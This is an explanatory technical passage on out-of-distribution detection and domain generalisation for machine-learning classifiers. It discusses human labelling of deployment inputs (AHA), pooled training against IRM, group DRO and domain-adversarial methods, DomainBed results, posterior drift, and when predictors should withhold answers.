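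The version "without" labelled OOD examples still used some for tuning. Hofmann and colleagues chose its settings, including β, by how well each version detected validation documents from C4. A developer with no OOD data might get worse results.

In English–French translation, where they used 100,000 labelled OOD sentences, the same measure gave a mixed picture.

| Test data | Misses, no labelled OOD examples in training | Misses, 100,000 labelled OOD examples |
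|---|---|---|
| IT texts | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| News discussions, development set | 87.9% | 49.0% |
| News discussions, test set | 89.1% | 49.5% |
| News, 2014 | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| Medical texts | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Legal texts | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Average | 75.3% | 49.4% |

The average improved by 26 points, but misses on medical texts rose by 18 points. AUROC on medical texts went up slightly, from 0.802 to 0.813, so anyone checking only AUROC would not have noticed the increase in misses. As with Deep SAD, labelled examples made some unseen shifts harder to detect, even with a distance score.

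The Gaussian example suggests why. If a detector of this type learned a single vector along x₁, its score would be proportional to x₁². It would flag the input at x₁ = −10 and, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, would miss only 4.2% of the OOD data centred at x₁ = −4, on which the combined rule failed. But it would miss the input at x₂ = 20, which would score zero. The squared score can detect inputs on both sides of the ID data, but only in directions that the learned vectors cover. A separate distance detector fitted to all 100 numbers would still be useful for inputs that are unusual in other directions.

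### Human labels for inputs from deployment

All these remedies rely on guesses about which inputs the detector will receive. After deployment, the developer can examine the actual inputs, and Hodge and colleagues count monitoring and a plan for updates among the tasks of deployment. The inputs come without labels, so somebody has to read them, and the developer has to choose which ones.

Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, had people label the inputs that looked most unusual, measured by how much training on each would change the classifier. This finds many OOD inputs, but a detector probably already handles the most extreme ones correctly. Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *AHA*, therefore choose inputs for which the current detector's output is least certain. Both methods assume that the incoming data mix familiar images, images of known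 classes in a new style, and images of new classes. Annotators label each image with its class, or "OOD" if it belongs to no known class. Images with a class help train the predictor, and those marked "OOD" train the detector.

AHA first ranks the unlabelled inputs by OOD score. It then looks for the cutoff below which known-class inputs outnumber new-class inputs by the largest margin. Suppose ten inputs, in order of rising score, are K K K N K K N N K N, where K stands for a known class and N for a new one. The cutoff falls after the sixth input, because the first six contain five Ks and one N, and that margin of four is the largest at any position. Known and new classes are about equally common around the cutoff.

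Since the labels are unknown at first, AHA uses half its labeling budget to find the cutoff. It repeatedly requests the label of a random input in the current search range, updates its estimate of the margins and narrows the range. Each update uses all the labels collected so far, because both groups occur at most scores and a single label can be misleading. AHA uses the other half of the budget to label the inputs closest to the cutoff, in equal numbers on either side.

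Bai, Zhang and Nowak compared AHA with SCONE, a method that learns from the same incoming images without human labels. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and half of the incoming images had added noise and a tenth came from another dataset. When the detector accepted 95% of ID images, AHA with 1,000 labels had an average miss rate of 3.5% over five datasets of new classes, compared with 19.3% for SCONE. Accuracy on noisy images of known classes rose from 85% to 90%.

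They also varied the number of labels, using a mix with more new-class images, all of which were textures. The alternative was to label the images with the highest OOD scores.

| Human labels | Misses, highest scores labelled | Misses, AHA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| 500 | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

With 500 labels, selecting the images with the highest scores gave 413 images of textures and 87 noisy images of known classes. AHA selected 264 images of textures, 219 noisy images of known classes and 17 ordinary in-distribution images. This more balanced set helped both the detector and the predictor.

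Most of the improvement came from having any labels. In the original mix with textures as the new classes, SCONE missed 37%, while a detector with 1,000 randomly chosen labels missed 9.5%. When images were ranked by their effect on training, AHA missed 5.6%, and a detector trained with labels for the highest-scoring images, as Bai, Du and colleagues had done, missed 4.9%. Whether AHA beats this simpler rule therefore depends on which score is used. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to adapt the threshold as well as the score.

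The AHA experiments are good evidence that a few hundred labels can teach a detector about a shift that has already appeared. They don't measure how it handles the next shift, because the new-class test images came from the same datasets as the labelled ones. Selecting inputs to label by OOD score can also miss a new kind of input that the detector confidently accepts. Such inputs have low scores, so few of them will be among the highest-scoring inputs or near the cutoff.

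A developer can look for unnoticed kinds of input by having people label a random sample of the inputs the detector accepts. If 1% of the accepted inputs are of an unnoticed kind, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a kind that makes up 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 labels, so random checks are more practical for finding common failures than rare ones.

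## Training the predictor itself with domain labels

A hospital with a new scanner usually needs a predictor that classifies the new images correctly, not only a detector that flags them. In domain generalisation, researchers try to train such a predictor on several labelled domains without any data from the new one. The training set might contain tissue images from three hospitals, where each image has a class label ("tumour" or "no tumour") and an implicit domain label, the hospital. Images from all three hospitals are ID, and images from a fourth are OOD.

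The simplest approach, *pooled training*, ignores the domain labels and minimises the average loss over all the examples. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation. The three best-known alternatives use the domain labels during training, but the trained predictor still receives only the input.

### Features that hide the domain

Domain-adversarial training removes from the embeddings whatever shows which domain an input came from. The predictor has two parts: a feature extractor h, which turns an input x into an embedding, and a head f, which computes the class from the embedding. During training there is also a domain classifier g, which computes the domain from the same embedding. For examples with class y and domain d, and a classification loss ℓ, the objective is

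$$\min_{h,f}\;\max_{g}\;\sum_{(x,y,d)}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(h(x)),y\bigr)-\lambda\,\ell\bigl(g(h(x)),d\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Each training step changes g so that it identifies the domain better, and changes h so that g does worse. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts. If training succeeds with three equally common hospitals, g can do no better than assign each a probability of one third. A head that works on one hospital's embeddings should then work on the others', and the developer hopes that the fourth hospital's embeddings will look the same.

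The method can reduce accuracy when the classes are more common in some domains than in others. Suppose 80% of the images from one hospital show a tumour, but only 20% of those from another. If the embeddings have the same distribution at both, the head must predict "tumour" for the same share p of images at both. Its error is then at least |0.8 − p| at the first hospital and |0.2 − p| at the second. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error across the two hospitals is at least 30%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a variant that avoids this problem by matching the embeddings within each class. It also describes CORAL, a simpler related method that matches only the mean and covariance of the embeddings.

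### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps features whose relation to the class is the same in every domain. If R_d is the average loss in domain d, the objective is

$$\min_{h,f}\sum_d R_d(f\circ h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\in\arg\min_{f'}R_d(f'\circ h)\ \text{for every } d.$$

The condition means that no domain would do better with its own head. Researchers often illustrate it with Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which how well colour predicts the label varies by domain. Suppose a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour does so 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another. A predictor trained on the pooled data relies on colour, which is right 85% of the time on average. In a new domain where the colours are reversed, that rule might be right only 10% of the time.

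IRM rejects colour because the best head would give the label that colour indicates a probability of 0.9 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other, and one head can't do both. With shape, the best probability is 0.75 in both domains. This works only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities, because following the colour gives the best yes-or-no answers in both domains. If colour were right 90% of the time in both training domains, IRM would rely on it as well.

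### The worst domain's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever training domain currently has the highest:

$$\min_{f,h}\;\max_d\;R_d(f\circ h).$$

During training, Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with larger losses. If the new domain is a mixture of the training domains, such as a laboratory that receives images from all three hospitals, its loss is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the largest of them. Group DRO makes that limit as low as possible. The limit doesn't apply to a domain that is unlike any mixture of the training domains.

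*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a small example in which domain labels change the result. A developer has to choose between two rules for a yes-or-no question.

| | Error in half the domains | Error in the other half | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rule | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Uneven rule | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

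Pooled training selects the uneven rule because its average error is lower, which is the right choice if only the average matters. But the uneven rule does no better than chance in half the domains, and a developer who has discarded the domain labels sees only its overall error rate of 25%.

Adding domains here only makes pooled training more likely to pick the uneven rule. Group DRO picks the steady rule once the training data include at least one domain from the half where the uneven rule fails. If the developer draws five domains at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one comes from that half.

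In general, the number of domains a developer needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the *domain shattering dimension*. For an acceptable error τ and a margin α, the available rules shatter a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups (one may be empty), some rule has an error below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest set the rules can shatter.

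In the example, let τ be 35% and α be four percentage points, so an error below 31% is good and one above 35% is bad. The two rules shatter any single domain from the half where the uneven rule fails, because the steady rule is good there and the uneven rule is bad. Shattering two domains would take four rules, one for each way of labeling them good or bad, so the dimension is 1.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if a developer trains on n domains and minimises the worst error, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of new domains with an error above τ is at most of the order of

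$$\frac{k\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where k is the dimension. No method can do much better in general. They also show that k is at most of the order of v log(1/α) for rules with VC dimension v, so rules that are learnable within one domain are also learnable across a family of domains, given enough of them.

The theorem assumes that some available rule does well in every domain of the family, and that the training domains and the new one are drawn at random from that family. Three university hospitals are not a random sample of all hospitals, and even if they were, the bound guarantees nothing with only three domains.

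### DomainBed and later comparisons

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation, but they had tested them on different datasets with different networks, and some had not reported how they chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare nine methods, including pooled training, under equal conditions on seven image datasets. One of these, PACS, shows the same seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Another, Terra Incognita, contains pictures from camera traps at four locations.

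For each dataset, they hid one domain, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one, repeating this for every domain. They tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings per hidden domain. Including three repetitions of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-out examples from the training domains, and the second leaves out each training domain in turn and measures accuracy on it. The third uses examples from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have. The table gives the average accuracy on hidden domains over all seven datasets.

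| Method | Settings chosen on held-out examples | Settings chosen on left-out training domains | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of the nine methods beat pooled training by more than one point on average, regardless of how they chose the settings. Their pooled training also did better than all previously published results. They attributed this to a larger network, more image augmentation and careful tuning. They left open the possibility that the specialised methods could sometimes help, since each relies on an assumption about the new domain that nobody can test in advance.

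IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it reached 70.2% and pooled training reached 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69% and pooled training 71%. When the settings were chosen on held-out examples from the training domains, the lead on Colored MNIST disappeared (51.8% against 52.0%). The invented colour example would suggest this result, because a predictor that uses colour scores well on those examples. Choosing settings on them therefore favours settings under which IRM fails to stop the predictor from using colour.

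Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found a weakness in these tests. For most datasets, training started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which resemble some of the test domains. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, and training the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the accuracy therefore came from pretraining rather than the training domains. On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like photographs, training only the last layer gave 46%, against 77% for the whole network.

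They then reran ten methods on five datasets, starting from networks pretrained without class labels. Pooled training averaged 65.7%, IRM 65.5%, group DRO 64.9% and CORAL 67.8%. CORAL's lead shrank to 0.1 points with a vision transformer. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of the training run and needs no domain labels, scored highest with both networks.

*High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results. On five of the DomainBed datasets, pooled training had an average accuracy of 67.8% and CORAL 67.3%. Averaging the weights of 18 separately trained models raised the average to 69.0%. The paper's own method reached 69.1% with a single model. At each training step, it temporarily restores the pretrained values of a random 80% of the network's convolutional filters, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state. Neither improvement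 depends on domain labels, so a developer should probably work on the pretrained model, tuning and weight averaging before trying a method that does.

### When the right answer depends on the domain

Pooled training may be hard to beat partly because these benchmarks suit it. One rule can recognise a dog in both a photograph and a cartoon, so the predictor doesn't need information about the style. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which no single rule is correct in every domain. *Posterior drift* means that p(y|x) differs between domains, so the same input can have different correct labels. In sentiment analysis, for example, annotators disagree about how positive a sentence is, and each annotator can count as a domain.

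Suppose two equally large groups of annotators label sentences as positive or negative. On 80% of sentences, both groups favor the same label, and each gives it 90% of the time. On the other 20%, one group says "positive" 90% of the time and the other says "negative" equally often. A predictor that is given only the sentence has an error rate of at least 10% on the first kind and 50% on the second, or 18% overall. If it is also given the annotator's group, its overall error rate can fall to 10%.

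Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let m be metadata about the domain, such as an annotator's age, and let the margin γ(x, m) be the difference between the probabilities of the likeliest label and the runner-up. If f_pool is the best predictor that sees only x, and f_m the best that also sees m, the reduction in error lies between

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf 1\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_m\}\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\bigl(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_m\bigr).$$

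In the example, the two predictors disagree on a tenth of the cases (half the annotators, on a fifth of the sentences), and the margin on those cases is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The reduction must therefore be between 8 and 10 points, and it is in fact 8. If one rule is best in every domain, the two predictors agree, and metadata can't lower the best achievable error.

The predictor must receive the metadata at test time as well as in training to get this benefit. IRM, group DRO and CORAL can't provide this benefit because their trained predictors take only the input. When no description of the new domain is available, the predictor can use a sample of unlabelled inputs from that domain instead.

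Zhu and colleagues added each annotator's profile to the text in an experiment on sentences rated from 1 to 5. Accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 49.1% for both pooled training and group DRO. A 41-point gain from facts such as age and region is surprisingly large. If the profiles are detailed enough to identify individual annotators, the model may have learned their individual habits, which would not help with new annotators.

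Their test on Amazon reviews is probably a better guide, because all 1,334 reviewers in the test set were new. The model predicted a review's star rating and also received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. This raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. In the benchmark's official leaderboard results, which used a different language model, group DRO had a tenth-percentile accuracy of 53.3%. This was slightly below the 54.2% for pooled training, even though the measure is close to what group DRO is meant to improve.

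On PACS, where one rule fits every style, a text description of the style raised the accuracy of a small version of DINOv2 from 87.6% to 89.0%. A larger version gained only 0.2 points. Zhu and colleagues had predicted this difference, because a small model may be unable to represent the single best rule and can then benefit from the description.

### Failures in distant domains

Accuracy can vary widely between new domains. When Yu and colleagues trained on the clip art, infographics and paintings in DomainNet, a dataset with 345 classes, accuracy was 61% on photographs, 48% on sketches and 11% on Quick Draw doodles.

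In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues divide the error in a new domain into four parts to show where a predictor goes wrong. They measure four error rates in turn, and each increase from one to the next is the error added by one kind of failure. The two predictors in the table are invented.

| Error rate | Predictor with a poor head | Predictor with poor features |
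|---|---|---|
| On the training domains | 2% | 2% |
| In the new domain, with a head fitted to that domain | 4% | 24% |
| In the new domain, with one head fitted to all domains | 7% | 27% |
| In the new domain, with the actual head | 30% | 30% |

Both predictors err 30% of the time in the new domain. With the poor head, 23 of those 30 percentage points appear in the last step. A head that works in every domain exists for these embeddings, but training found a different one. With the poor features, 22 points appear in the second row, so the embeddings have lost the information that separates the classes, and no new head can restore it. The other two kinds of failure are a high error on the training domains, and embeddings that place the classes differently in the new domain, so that no single head suits all domains. The calculation requires class labels from the new domain, so a developer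 has to do it on a held-out domain.

On a version of Colored MNIST in which every domain had its own set of colours, even pooled training produced embeddings from which the training domains could not be told apart. The new domain's embeddings still differed from those of the training domains, and the error there usually exceeded 80%. The one exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between embedding and domain. At the right penalty weight, its error in the new domain was 9%, the same as in training. At a tenth of that weight, the error stayed above 70%, and at much larger weights the embeddings also lost the class information.

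Hiding the domain successfully did not guarantee good results either. Galstyan and colleagues also used Camelyon17, a set of tumour-labelled tissue images from five hospitals. The embeddings of an unseen hospital did become hard to distinguish from the rest, but its classes also became harder to separate. This loss of class separation was the largest source of error for the predictors that otherwise did well.

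They then froze the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet without class labels and trained only the head. The error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for pooled training from scratch. IRM and group DRO did no better on the same frozen features, at 8.1% and 7.8%. The comparison changed the network and the pretraining as well as the freezing, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, good general features again mattered more than the domain labels.

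Accuracy at the fourth hospital, the validation domain, was almost uncorrelated with accuracy at the fifth. Good accuracy on one held-out domain may therefore be weak evidence of good accuracy on another.

Because accuracy in a new domain is hard to predict, a predictor trained for domain generalisation still needs a way to withhold answers. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) applied nine OOD scores to nine classifiers, some trained on pooled data and some with specialised methods, on 32 combinations of training and test domains. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The accepted inputs form the *competence region*, where the classifier should be reliable. The table gives medians for two of the scores.

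| Dataset and score | New-domain images accepted | Accuracy on accepted images, compared with all new-domain images | Accuracy on accepted images, compared with ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, nearest-neighbour distance | 66% | +11 points | 0 points |
| PACS, classifier's confidence | 84% | +7 points | −4 points |
| Terra Incognita, nearest-neighbour distance | 37% | +32 points | −8 points |
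| Terra Incognita, classifier's confidence | 85% | +4 points | −38 points |

On PACS, when the nearest-neighbour distance was used as a filter, the classifier answered two thirds of the images from a new style about as accurately as ID images. Accuracy fell much further at a new camera location in Terra Incognita, where the classifier's confidence was nearly useless as a filter. The nearest-neighbour distance worked much better there, but it rejected most of the images, and accuracy on the rest was still below the ID level. The Mahalanobis distance raised accuracy by only 5 points on that dataset, so the choice of distance matters a great deal.

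Within the competence region, the specialised methods were not consistently more accurate than pooled training. Müller and colleagues also added images of classes that were not in the classifier's training data. The distance-based scores that had done well before were more reliable than class confidence for rejecting these images.

### What the training domains must share with the new one

No training method can work for every conceivable new domain. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, therefore assume that the correct label depends on the embedding in the same way everywhere, and that every domain's embeddings stay close to a shared reference distribution ν, the average over all domains in the family. They measure closeness by

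$$C=\sup_D\int\Bigl(\frac{dD}{d\nu}\Bigr)^2 d\nu ,$$

where dD/dν is the density of domain D relative to the reference. If every domain matched the reference exactly, C would be 1. If one domain's embeddings were spread evenly over a region that holds a tenth of the reference distribution, its relative density there would be 10 and its integral 10² × 0.1 = 10. If some of its embeddings lay where the reference has no probability at all, the theory would not cover that domain.

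Other things being equal, one term in their upper bound on the error is proportional to √((C − 1)/m), where m is the number of training domains. If C rises from 2 to 10, keeping that term constant takes nine times as many training domains. In their experiments, adding training domains usually narrowed the gap between the training error and the error in a new domain, but the effect was erratic for photographs in PACS and weak for clip art in Office-Home.

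Overlap alone is not enough. Galstyan and colleagues prove that if the embeddings within each class have the same distribution in every domain, including the new one, a predictor that makes no errors on the training domains also makes none on the new domain. A developer can check this condition across the training domains but not for a domain that has yet to appear. If the correct label depends on the domain, the relationship between metadata and labels must also hold in the new domain.

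The training domains also have to differ from one another in the ways that the new domain will differ from them. If all three training hospitals use the same make of scanner, none of these methods can learn which image features depend on the scanner, and adding a fourth hospital with that scanner helps little.
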